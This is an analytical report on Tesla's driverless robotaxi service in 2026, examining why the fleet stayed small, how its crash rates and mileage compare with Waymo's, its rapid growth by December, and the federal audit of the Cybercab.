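Musk gave a reason closer to the second explanation. Gizmodo reported in late May that Musk said the programme was waiting for safety improvements to the software, due later in 2026 or in early 2027. What Tesla told JPMorgan in August also supports the second explanation, because a company whose software was ready would not need to wait for the next version before expanding.

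JPMorgan had little evidence about whether Tesla could have run a large robotaxi fleet safely. A count of registered cars doesn't show how often remote staff have to help, and 380,000 miles is too few to measure a crash rate. "Deliberate" was a reasonable description of Tesla's decision, but it gave investors no good reason to think a large fleet would have been safe.

### The target after the Cybercab

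Gupta left the target at $445 on 4 September, after Tesla presented the Cybercab (*JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026)). That month the bank also expected nearly all the robotaxi money to go to Tesla and very little to people who own Teslas, according to Duprey (2026) in *The Tesla Network Is Dead*. Shareholders would gain from that, but Tesla would also have to pay for most of the fleet, which customers would have provided under Musk's 2016 plan.

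On 28 September Gupta cut the target to $415 because he expected Tesla to sell fewer cars, according to another dpa-AFX bulletin, also titled *JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026). He raised it to $430 on 22 October, the day after the third-quarter results (*ANALYSE-FLASH*, 2026). Every change he made after June followed quarterly results or a new forecast of car sales. He did not change the target in response to the Cybercab's arrival, which management had told him to wait for.

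*JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026) reported on 7 December on a note in which Gupta wrote that robotaxis were spreading faster. He kept his neutral rating and $430 target. The target was about 5% above the previous Friday's share price and, after the shares fell that morning, as much as 20% above the market price.

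## Why was Tesla's fleet still so small?

In July 2026 Tesla's executives gave several reasons for having so few driverless cars, including caution, local rules, operating problems and a new car that wasn't ready. The best-supported explanation is that the software wasn't reliable enough to run hundreds of driverless cars. Musk called reliability the only real limit on growth.

### What the executives said in July

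Before the Austin launch in 2025, Musk described Tesla's technology as "a general solution that works anywhere", unlike Waymo's practice of preparing one city at a time. A Reuters story in The Standard (2026) contrasted this claim with the earnings call of 22 July 2026, when executives spoke at length about the difficulties of individual cities. In January, Tesla planned to add seven metropolitan areas by the end of June, but only Dallas and Houston opened in time. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, with Orlando and Tampa opening the day before the call. Phoenix and Las Vegas had still not opened.

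Musk said on the call that Tesla was expanding "as fast as humanly possible" while trying not to harm anyone (Tesla, 2026). He noted that about 30,000 to 40,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly without press coverage. But if a Tesla robotaxi injured even one person, he said, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down at once. His fear is reasonable. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the service the following year.

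Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked what kept Tesla from running hundreds of cars instead of dozens. Elluswamy, the head of AI, replied that Tesla wanted to prove its software in many cities, and that a few cars could cover a lot of miles because they drive almost continuously. Taneja, the finance chief, wanted to fix software and operating problems in a small fleet before expanding. Musk said the Cybercab needed its own driving data. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said rules vary by city and state.

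Musk had already given a simpler answer when he told a Bank of America analyst that the "march of nines" was the only thing really constraining growth. He meant the slow work of raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%, then to 99.99% and so on, with each extra nine cutting failures to a tenth. His ideal was 99.999999%. He didn't say what that percentage measured, but if it is the share of miles driven without a serious failure, it allows one failure per 100 million miles. That is close to the rate of road deaths with human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Musk's figure for road deaths works out to one per 80 to 107 million miles.

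Caution and unreliable software are much the same explanation, because Tesla would have had little reason to hold back if it had known its cars were safe enough.

Caution also doesn't explain why the fleet with monitors shrank. A careful company could put many cars on the road with monitors and record how often the monitors had to step in. Yet by Robotaxi Tracker's count, the total active fleet, including cars with monitors and drivers, had fallen by about four-fifths by late May. Tesla may have thought that its nearly 1.5 million paying FSD users already provided this kind of test at no cost to Tesla.

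The robotaxis were already running early builds of version 15 of the software, which Elluswamy expected to make the cars "ridiculously safe" once it was finished. Tesla later told JPMorgan that the next large expansion depended on this version, which again suggests that the software determined how fast the fleet grew.

The idea of a general solution has some support. Tesla opened in three Florida cities within three weeks, which would have been difficult if each city had needed months of preparation. But it chose quieter neighbourhoods outside the city centres, so these launches were an easy test of it.

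### Did regulation hold Tesla back?

Texas's authorisation rules took effect only on 28 May 2026, so they can't explain why the fleet was small in the first eleven months of Tesla's Austin service. A company now has to vouch for its cars and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The state can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the cars endanger the public, which gives a company a reason to avoid accidents, but it doesn't test the cars or limit their number.

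The law was not the bottleneck, or Tesla would have used nearly every car it could register. It had 84 registered cars in late June but only about 30 active unsupervised ones in late July. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that Tesla had registered 181 by mid-August. Waymo had registered 640 by late June under the same rules.

Moravy's point about cities mostly doesn't apply in Texas and Florida, the only states where Tesla offered unsupervised rides. Both states bar cities from writing their own rules for driverless cars, although a company may still need an airport's permission to operate there.

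Rules matter more in other states. California requires data that Tesla has been reluctant to provide. When an analyst raised possible state requirements about sensors, Moravy called developments in New Jersey "a little bit disheartening". A state that required lidar would exclude every Tesla robotaxi. But rules in New Jersey and California can't explain why there were only about 20 driverless Teslas in Austin. Another analyst asked whether Tesla needed anything more from the federal government to increase the number of Cybercabs, and Moravy's short answer was no.

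### Cleaning, charging and remote help

Taneja didn't say which operating problems he meant. Cleaning and charging probably didn't keep the fleet at 30 cars, because Tesla already runs a large charging network and many service centres. Waymo was also keeping about 300 cars clean and charged in Austin.

Remote help is a more serious problem because the need for it depends on how often the software gets stuck, which Tesla doesn't publish. Tesla could probably afford the staff, though. If each car drove 190 miles a day and needed a ten-minute call every 50 miles, a fleet of 300 would make about 1,140 calls a day. Handling them would take 190 hours, or about 24 eight-hour shifts.

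The bigger risk is that the remote operator crashes the car. In May 2026 a driverless Tesla in Houston stopped on a dead-end street. A remote operator trying to get it out drove over a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to *Report 13781-15395* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Remote operators had already driven one Tesla into a metal fence in July 2025 and another into a construction barricade in January 2026.

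Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) pointed out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision, which is true by definition because the reports only cover crashes. The comparison with Waymo is more useful. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff don't drive the car but give it advice, which it can accept or reject. They do have a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

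Driving a car remotely also requires a good connection. Musk said on the July call that mobile coverage was patchy even in Silicon Valley. He said Tesla was fitting the Cybercab with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly so that robotaxis wouldn't get stranded.

### Was Tesla waiting for the Cybercab?

Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Tesla started building Cybercabs in April and that its employees were riding in them at the Austin factory by July. The Cybercab has a new chassis, so Musk wanted more driving data before putting many on the road, and Tesla fitted some with steering wheels and pedals to collect it. This explains why the public couldn't yet ride in a Cybercab, but not why the fleet was still so small, because Tesla already had millions of Model 3s and Model Ys on the road and didn't need to collect the same data for them.

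Elluswamy also said that Tesla had set its Cybercab production targets to roughly match the growth it expected in unsupervised miles. A shortage of Cybercabs was therefore probably not the main limit on the fleet's size.

### "Zero notable incidents"

Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He added that any crash reports involved others hitting a stationary Tesla.

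The second claim is wrong. NHTSA's *Report 13781-15399* (2026) describes a Tesla in Dallas in May that turned into a car park at 5 mph with its automated system on and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance. The car in Houston was also moving when it hit the stump. Neither report mentions a safety monitor, and Tesla had launched the services in both cities as unsupervised. Whether these crashes were "notable" is a matter of opinion. Nobody was hurt, and both cars were empty and moving slowly.

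Tesla reported at least four other crashes in Texas in May and June, and in each, another vehicle hit the Tesla. A construction truck reversed into one in Austin. An SUV backed into another that had a passenger inside in an Austin car park, and NHTSA's *Report 13781-15342* (2026) gives the Tesla's speed as zero. A third was hit while waiting at a red light, and a fourth while parked in a Dallas alley.

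The earlier crashes, between July 2025 and March 2026, all involved cars with monitors. Tesla was the only company reporting automated-driving crashes that withheld its descriptions of them as confidential. It released them in May 2026. In *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, Alvarez (2026) sorted the 17 crashes by who made contact. Another road user hit the Tesla in eight cases, remote operators crashed it in two, and the self-driving car made contact in the other seven. One involved a dog that ran into the road, and another followed a puncture. In the other five, the car touched a chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a kerb or a parked tow truck.

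The average speed was 5.9 mph. In the worst injury, a safety monitor reported pain after an SUV rear-ended the car. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most of the crashes were not the self-driving system's fault. That is fair if the remote operators' crashes don't count against the system, but they do count against the service, because a robotaxi company has to get its stuck cars moving again.

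### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

In January, before Tesla released these descriptions, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had one crash per 55,000 miles. It divided about 500,000 miles, from a chart in Tesla's results, by the nine crashes reported from July to November 2025. Fortune (2026) got a similar result in February from 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 miles.

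| Who was driving | Miles per crash | What counts as a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla robotaxis, Electrek's estimate | 55,000 | Any crash Tesla had to report to NHTSA |
| Tesla robotaxis, Fortune's estimate | 57,000 | The same |
| American drivers | 500,000 | Crashes reported to the police |
| American drivers | 200,000 | The same, plus an estimate of unreported crashes |
| American drivers, Tesla's own benchmark | 229,000 | Minor collisions |

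Tesla's 55,000 miles per crash and the human figure of 500,000 cover different kinds of crashes, so the ninefold gap between them is misleading. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and there was an injury or a certain amount of property damage. That includes many scrapes that no driver would report to the police. Tesla's crash rate is 3.6 times the estimated human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles.

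Even this comparison makes Tesla look worse than it should. If the human figure divides all crashes by all miles, as such figures usually do, it counts a two-car collision once, even though two drivers were involved. Humans also drive many of their miles on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

The robotaxi mileage is also uncertain. Fortune reported 700,000 paid miles by November, which would change the January estimate to one crash per 78,000 miles. But only six of the 17 crash descriptions mention a passenger, so the cars must also have driven a fair distance empty, and counting those miles would lower the crash rate. However, Tesla's later totals include the Bay Area, where a driver sits behind the wheel. If the 2025 totals did too, the cars in Austin drove fewer miles than these estimates assume and crashed more often per mile. The monitors also probably prevented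 some crashes, so the software alone might have crashed more often.

Waymo is a better comparison because it reports crashes under the same federal rules. Alvarez counted 46 monthly reports from Waymo for June, plus 22 reports of more serious crashes submitted in July. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo drove about 16.7 million miles in a month. That is one report per 250,000 to 360,000 miles, depending on how many of the 22 crashes happened in June. If all six of Tesla's crashes in May and June involved unsupervised cars, Tesla had one crash per 63,000 miles over its 380,000 miles.

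With only six crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's crash rate runs from one per 29,000 miles to one per 173,000. Five of the six cars were empty, and the 380,000 miles may cover only trips with paying customers. If Tesla's cars drove as far empty as they did with passengers, the upper end of the range rises to about one crash per 345,000 miles, and Tesla could be doing as well as Waymo. Tesla's record is probably worse, but there isn't enough data to be sure.

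Outsiders have to make these estimates because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive. In a letter published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the regulator to require companies to report their mileage and fleet sizes (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

### What 380,000 miles can prove

Tesla's unsupervised cars had no known serious crashes by late July. How reassuring this is depends on how many serious crashes one would expect in 380,000 miles.

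Suppose serious crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

e^(−*λn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. With no crashes in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 3 ÷ *n*. For Tesla, it is

3 ÷ 380,000 ≈ 1 per 127,000 miles.

Tesla's clean record is thus compatible with a serious crash every 127,000 miles. That would be terrible, because American drivers have police-reported crashes of any kind, usually minor ones, only about a quarter as often. An average driver would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash.

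Proving that robotaxis kill people no more often than human drivers do takes far longer. At one death per 80 to 107 million miles for humans, Tesla would need roughly 240 to 320 million miles without a death. If it was driving about 38,000 miles a week in July, as steady growth of 10% a week implies, reaching 240 million would take more than 120 years at that pace, or about 67 weeks if the growth continued. A company that keeps its fleet small to avoid accidents therefore takes very long to show that a large one would be safe.

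Waymo has much more evidence of safety than Tesla. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, based on well over 100 million driverless miles. By March 2026 Waymo had driven 220 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported Waymo's claim of 94% fewer injury crashes and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in the cities where Waymo operates. The 94% may refer only to serious injuries, as the earlier claim did.

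CleanTechnica reported a later update covering 270 million miles, over which Waymo's cars avoided an estimated total of nearly 1,000 injuries, or about 3.7 per million miles. If Tesla's cars were as safe as Waymo's, they would have prevented only about 1.4 injuries in 380,000 miles, far too few to distinguish from luck.

Waymo produces these comparisons itself and has an interest in the result, and estimates of how human drivers would have done on the same streets are never exact. But chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference in a sample about 700 times the size of Tesla's.

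### Cameras, lidar and the "false summit"

Waymo doubts that Tesla's approach can achieve the reliability Musk wants. In August it published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which criticises most of Tesla's main technical choices without naming the company.

Waymo argues that cameras aren't enough. Cameras can read signs and see the colour of traffic lights, but lidar measures shapes and distances more precisely, and radar works through rain, fog and dust. When one sensor works poorly, the others can compensate. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, which help in poor visibility and let the computer use more of its processing power on whatever has changed.

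It also criticizes end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. It is hard to find out why such a network made a particular decision. Waymo uses large neural networks too, but a separate safety system checks every path they propose against traffic laws and physical limits. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in Waymo's cars, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

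Waymo also uses the term "false summit" for improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone. A person in the driver's seat deals with strange situations before the company can learn how the software would have handled them. Software can also seem finished to a car owner long before it is ready for a taxi fleet. If it needs help once every 10,000 miles, an owner might not have to step in for a year, but a fleet of 300 taxis, each driving 190 miles a day, would need help almost six times a day.

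Waymo has an interest in this argument. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the most driverless experience, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

Tesla replied on the July call that its record should end the claim that safe driving requires lidar, radar and detailed maps, but 380,000 miles is too little driving to refute that claim. Tesla's arguments about cost and data are better. Cameras are cheap, and Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) pointed out that Tesla owns its factories, while Waymo has to get vehicles from other carmakers. Tesla can also learn from the driving of its customers, whose large fleet encounters rare events much sooner. If its 1.5 million FSD users each drove just 100 miles a week with the software on, they would cover 150 million miles a week, almost 40 times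 as many as Waymo's robotaxis.

These miles are useful for training but weak evidence that the software can drive alone. Tesla executives have claimed that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human. The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, explains why such claims are unreliable. Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags went off with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader category. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. Even an accurate comparison would measure the safety of the software and an attentive driver together.

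There is some direct evidence that cameras are a weakness. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in which Teslas were using the driver-assistance software in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not warn the driver of its poor vision until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 the regulator moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, to a more detailed stage. It has not concluded that there is a defect, and nine crashes among so many cars are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Some of the crashes also involved older software than the robotaxis use.

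More sensors don't solve every problem either. Tesla robotaxis hit chains across car park entrances in September 2025 and May 2026, and Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped in crashes like the first. But Waymo's cars, which have lidar and radar, have also hit chains and gates. Because of those collisions, Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars over faulty software in 2025, a recall mentioned in CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

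Tesla's small fleet is better evidence against Musk's timetable than against using cameras. Musk forecast driverless rides for about half the US population by the end of 2025, and seven months later Tesla still didn't trust its software with more than a few dozen cars. But one slow year is too short a test to show that cameras can't work. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and needed more than 15 years to build its lead.

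## Did the growth of the fleet after September 2026 close the gap with Waymo?

Tesla greatly narrowed the gap but did not close it. By early December 2026, it had more cars registered in Texas than Waymo and was probably driving more driverless miles in Austin. Across the United States, Waymo was still driving perhaps two to three times as far as Tesla each week, down from 60 to 100 times as far in late July.

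### Registered cars in Texas

Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew from 84 cars in late June to 1,958 on 4 December. Most of the growth came after 3 September, when the Cybercab began carrying the public in Austin. Bloomberg reported the September figures in the table below, and CNBC reported the October ones. Teslarati and Tesla Mag, two sites that follow Tesla closely, reported the totals for 10 November and 4 December. The figures for 17 November come from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report on the state's records by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

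| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Model Ys | Tesla total | Waymo total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | 45 | about 375 | about 420 | – |
| 21 October | 449 | 362 | 811 | – |
| 10 November | 573 | 729 | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| 17 November | 773 | 734 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| 4 December | 1,224 | 734 | 1,958 | – |

Tesla first passed Waymo in cars registered in Texas on 10 November, by five. Waymo then regained the lead by 15, until Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and a Model Y on the afternoon of 17 November. The exact date means little, because Tesla can register 200 cars in an afternoon and so take the lead whenever it has enough of them. Waymo's registered fleet in Texas had also doubled since June, from 640 to 1,321 cars, including 447 Ojais, a newer model than its Jaguars.

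Tesla overtook Waymo mainly with Model Ys. IT之家 reported that the number of registered Cybercabs stayed at 573 from the end of October until 17 November. About 367 of the 491 cars that Tesla added between 21 October and 10 November were therefore Model Ys.

By late October Tesla had hundreds of Cybercabs, and it then doubled its number of Model Ys. This casts doubt on one explanation it gave JPMorgan in August, that it was limiting new Model Ys because Cybercabs were on the way. A lack of Cybercabs can't have been the main thing holding the fleet back in July. Tesla's behaviour makes more sense if it trusted its software more by the autumn, whichever car was running it.

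### Cars carrying passengers

Tesla can register a car without putting it into service, and many of its Cybercabs were not yet giving rides. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs by late November. Part of the difference is due to delay, because Tesla had registered 334 of the cars since 17 November, 285 of them on a single day, and riders had had little time to come across them. The 518 logged cars are equal to about two-thirds of the 773 registered before then.

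Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis nationwide at the start of December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The total may include cars Tesla no longer uses and Bay Area cars with a driver.

Mileage provides a check. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) put the fleet's distance at about 230,400 miles a day. If each Tesla drove 190 miles a day, as Waymo's Austin cars did in the spring, that would take

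230,400 ÷ 190 ≈ 1,200 cars.

The 518 Cybercabs that riders had logged and the 734 registered Model Ys add up to 1,252, close to both figures. An active fleet of 1,200 to 1,300 cars is therefore a reasonable estimate, though a Tesla may well drive less in a day than a Waymo, which would mean the fleet was larger.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October, so Tesla's active fleet was nearly a third the size of Waymo's, up from about 1% in July. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1,500 Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2026, including those with a human supervisor, now looks about right.

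### The October claim about Austin

In late October Musk wrote that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a Robotaxi Tracker chart showing that Tesla had driven 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor in the week to 18 October. The chart listed Waymo at 406,000 miles a week.

Lambert pointed out that the two figures cover different periods. Tesla publishes its mileage every week in a safety report, but Waymo reports more slowly, and its newest figure was the average for April to June. The chart therefore compared Tesla's best week ever with an average Waymo week from four months earlier. Tesla was not competing with Waymo in the way Musk meant that spring, because its entire unsupervised mileage up to 22 July was less than Waymo drove in Austin in a week.

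Tesla's total of 438,000 miles for the week was 30% higher than the previous week's, which must have been about 337,000. This was therefore the first week Tesla exceeded Waymo's spring average. Waymo could easily have been driving more than 438,000 miles a week in Austin by then, since it was adding cars in Texas throughout the year.

The claim is much easier to defend for December. Tesla's national mileage had almost tripled by then. Austin accounted for 78% of that mileage in October. Even if its share had since dropped to half because so many new cars went to Dallas, Tesla would have been driving about 800,000 miles a week in Austin. Waymo would have had to double its Austin mileage since the spring to keep up. That was possible, since its registered fleet in Texas did double, but the new cars also had to serve Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

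### The national gap

Tesla drove 558,000 miles without a monitor across all its cities in the week to 18 October. Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter, about seven times as many. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did in all its cities combined.

Tesla's daily distance then rose from about 80,600 miles (129,713 km) to 230,400 miles (370,793 km) in about six weeks, according to 常岩CY (2026), *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*. The higher figure is equivalent to about 1.61 million miles a week.

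| Period in 2026 | Tesla, miles a week | Waymo, miles a week | Waymo's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late July | 38,000 to 64,000 (estimate) | 3.90 million | 61 to 103 times |
| Week to 18 October | 558,000 | 3.90 million | 7 times |
| Early December, if Waymo had not grown | 1.61 million | 3.90 million | 2.4 times |
| Early December, if Waymo grew with its fleet | 1.61 million | 5.2 million (estimate) | 3.2 times |

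The last row assumes that Waymo's mileage grew in proportion to its fleet, which rose from about 3,000 cars in June to 4,000 in October. This may overstate its October mileage, because Waymo was still reporting more than 500,000 paid rides a week, the same figure as in June. If the true number was close to 500,000 on both dates, the average fell from about 24 rides per car per day to 18.

California publishes more recent data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was Waymo's busiest month in the state, but it followed a slow summer. Waymo was probably growing, but much more slowly than Tesla.

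Hubbard also found that Waymo drove nearly half its miles without a passenger. Waymo's totals include those miles. Tesla's weekly figures probably do too, since they come from a safety report and empty cars can also crash. But if Tesla counted only miles with paying customers, as it may have done in July, a fair comparison would cut Waymo's mileage roughly in half, and Waymo's lead in early December would be between 1.2 and 1.6 times. Waymo is ahead under all these assumptions, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

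Rides are harder to compare because Tesla publishes miles rather than rides. Waymo's cars drove about 7.8 miles for every paid ride, including miles without passengers. At that rate, Tesla's 1.61 million miles a week would mean about 207,000 rides, around two-fifths of Waymo's. The real number could be well below that if Tesla sent new cars out without passengers to gather data.

Tesla's mileage grew by about 17% a week between mid-October and early December. At that rate, it would reach 5.2 million miles a week in late January 2027. To do so, Tesla would need about 4,000 busy cars, more than three times as many as it seems to have had, and enough customers to fill them. Growth rates this high rarely last once a fleet is large, so late January is better treated as the earliest plausible date than as a forecast.

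### Ten million miles

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles. Kothari noted that it was unclear whether the total included rides with an employee on board or testing before the paid service began.

Tesla's earlier figures suggest that it covers unsupervised driving only. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported that total on 3 September, and by mid-October it was about 3.3 million. If the daily distance then rose steadily from 80,600 miles to 230,400 over 45 days, the fleet would have added

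45 × (80,600 + 230,400) ÷ 2 ≈ 7.0 million miles,

for a total of 10.3 million. Tesla had also driven about 2.1 million paid miles with employees on board by late July. With those included, it would have passed 10 million some time in November.

Tesla is better compared with Waymo now than with Waymo in its early years. At its spring pace, Waymo drives 10 million miles in about two and a half weeks. Its first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years, as Kothari noted, but most of that was research with people in the cars. Tesla started its service after Waymo had shown that a robotaxi service could work, and it had a car factory to draw on.

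### New cities and longer hours

Tesla opened unsupervised service in Fort Worth on 2 November and in San Antonio on 9 November. That brought the total to eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas and three in Florida. By 12 November the cars ran around the clock in all of them. Longer hours let more people use the service and raise each car's mileage, so not all of the autumn's growth in miles came from new cars.

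On the October earnings call, Elluswamy said that Cybercab rides would start in Dallas the following month, and they began on 19 November. Dallas was already Tesla's second-busiest market, with 608,130 unsupervised miles up to 18 October. Tesla planned to add Cybercabs in Miami on 10 December.

Tesla was slower to reach other states. It had planned to launch in Phoenix and Las Vegas by the end of June but still had not done so, although Nevada approved the service in August. In the Bay Area, every car still had a Tesla employee in the driver's seat. Waymo was operating in 15 major American cities in October.

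Tesla's Texas zones expanded quickly. The Austin service area grew from about 272 square miles earlier in the year to 443 in November and 689 in early December, when it reached Round Rock and the edges of Leander and Georgetown. The three Florida zones together covered only about 109 square miles.

Tesla's eight zones total about 1,620 square miles, more than the roughly 1,400 that Waymo covered in June. But Waymo had about 2.1 cars per square mile then, and Tesla had about 0.8 in December. If the same share of each fleet is free, the square-root rule for waiting times implies that a Tesla customer's nearest car would on average be about 1.7 times as far away as a Waymo customer's.

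### What passengers got from the Cybercab

The early reviews were mixed. A reviewer for The Verge, who rode in a Cybercab in its first week, found it pleasantly smooth but complained about long waits, awkward drop-off spots and hesitant driving. In early October, CNBC reported similar complaints from paying passengers about waits and cars that stopped in the wrong place, as well as problems with the doors. The News International's *Tesla’s Cybercab faces a tough test after rocky Austin debut* (2026) also mentioned safety concerns for first responders dealing with the car, which has no outside door handles.

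*Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rider's trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin. The trip took seven times as long as it should have because the Cybercab couldn't use highways. This is one person's account, but a car that has to stay off highways will have the same problem on any trip across a large city. Tesla has since more than doubled the Austin zone, which makes long trips more common.

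These complaints date from September and early October, when Tesla had far fewer cars, so the waits should have become shorter since. In July, Austin had about 12 square miles for every driverless Tesla. In October, Tesla said it was running more than 300 Cybercabs in the city, or less than one square mile per car.

The larger zone uses up some of that improvement. If the number of cars had stayed the same while the area grew from 272 square miles to 689, the average distance to the nearest free car would have risen by

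√(689 ÷ 272) − 1 ≈ 59%.

To keep waits constant, Tesla needed about two and a half times as many free cars in Austin. Its total mileage grew by slightly more than that from mid-October to early December, so waits may have stayed roughly the same, unless Dallas took most of the new cars. IT之家 also noted that enthusiasts had found places inside the new boundary where they couldn't book a ride. Nobody seems to have repeated Reuters' systematic test of waits from April, and a new one would be more informative than any of these calculations.

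### The federal audit

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. Many of the standards assume that a car has a driver, and a company whose car can't meet one may ask NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received an exemption in July for its own car without a steering wheel, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it.

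NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September, the day the public rides began. The notice, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), describes a car with no brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. The regulator wants to see the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, and in particular how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. That argument may be sensible for some rules, such as a requirement about the position of a brake pedal, which has little meaning in a car without one. But other rules protect passengers as well as drivers, and Tesla has an obvious interest in deciding that fewer rules apply.

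Tesla had until 30 October to give sworn answers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but that the public version contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the certification is sound. Musk announced a further regulatory approval in mid-November, but its scope is unclear, so it is poor evidence that NHTSA has accepted Tesla's reasoning.

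The audit matters more now than when it began. NHTSA estimated that it covered 1,000 vehicles, but by 4 December Tesla had registered 1,224 Cybercabs in Texas alone, 63% of its registered fleet there. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab broke the rules, it could order a recall, and Tesla might have to apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. Such exemptions have traditionally allowed at most 2,500 vehicles a year, too few for a fleet of a million. Tesla would still have a service of several hundred Model Ys, which have ordinary controls and would not be affected.

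Tesla is investing as though the audit will go well. It plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab. It also plans to spend €3 billion on its Berlin factory, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

Tesla also wants to sell the Cybercab to the public, a plan that Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reported in October. On 3 December Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" that month. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that the car will cost $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software, and will drive only inside certain zones. Musk admitted that Tesla had not finished the software that would keep a privately owned Cybercab from getting stuck. Tesla's staff can deal with a stuck car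 in the robotaxi service, but a private owner could not drive a stuck Cybercab away because it has no steering wheel. Tesla plans to admit customers' own cars to its fleet in the second quarter of 2027. The problem would be milder for a Model Y, because its owner can drive it home.

### School zones

On 9 October NHTSA opened a second review, this one into whether Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones. It is responding to a September petition and has to decide whether the complaint justifies a full investigation. The evidence consists of three social media videos and four incidents in NHTSA's own count, with no crashes or injuries, which is little for a fleet that drove hundreds of thousands of miles a week.

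Waymo has had a worse problem near schools. Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct the software. This happened despite Waymo's longer record, and the company kept expanding after the recall. A finding against Tesla probably wouldn't stop its expansion either if an update fixed the fault.

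### July's criticisms, five months later

The simplest criticism in July was that Tesla couldn't run more than a few dozen cars without staff on board. By December it was running more than a thousand without staff. The fleet drove 10 million miles without lidar, which is evidence against the claim that its earlier small size proved cameras would never be good enough. JPMorgan's analysts, who had expected growth to speed up between late 2026 and early 2027, were slightly too cautious.

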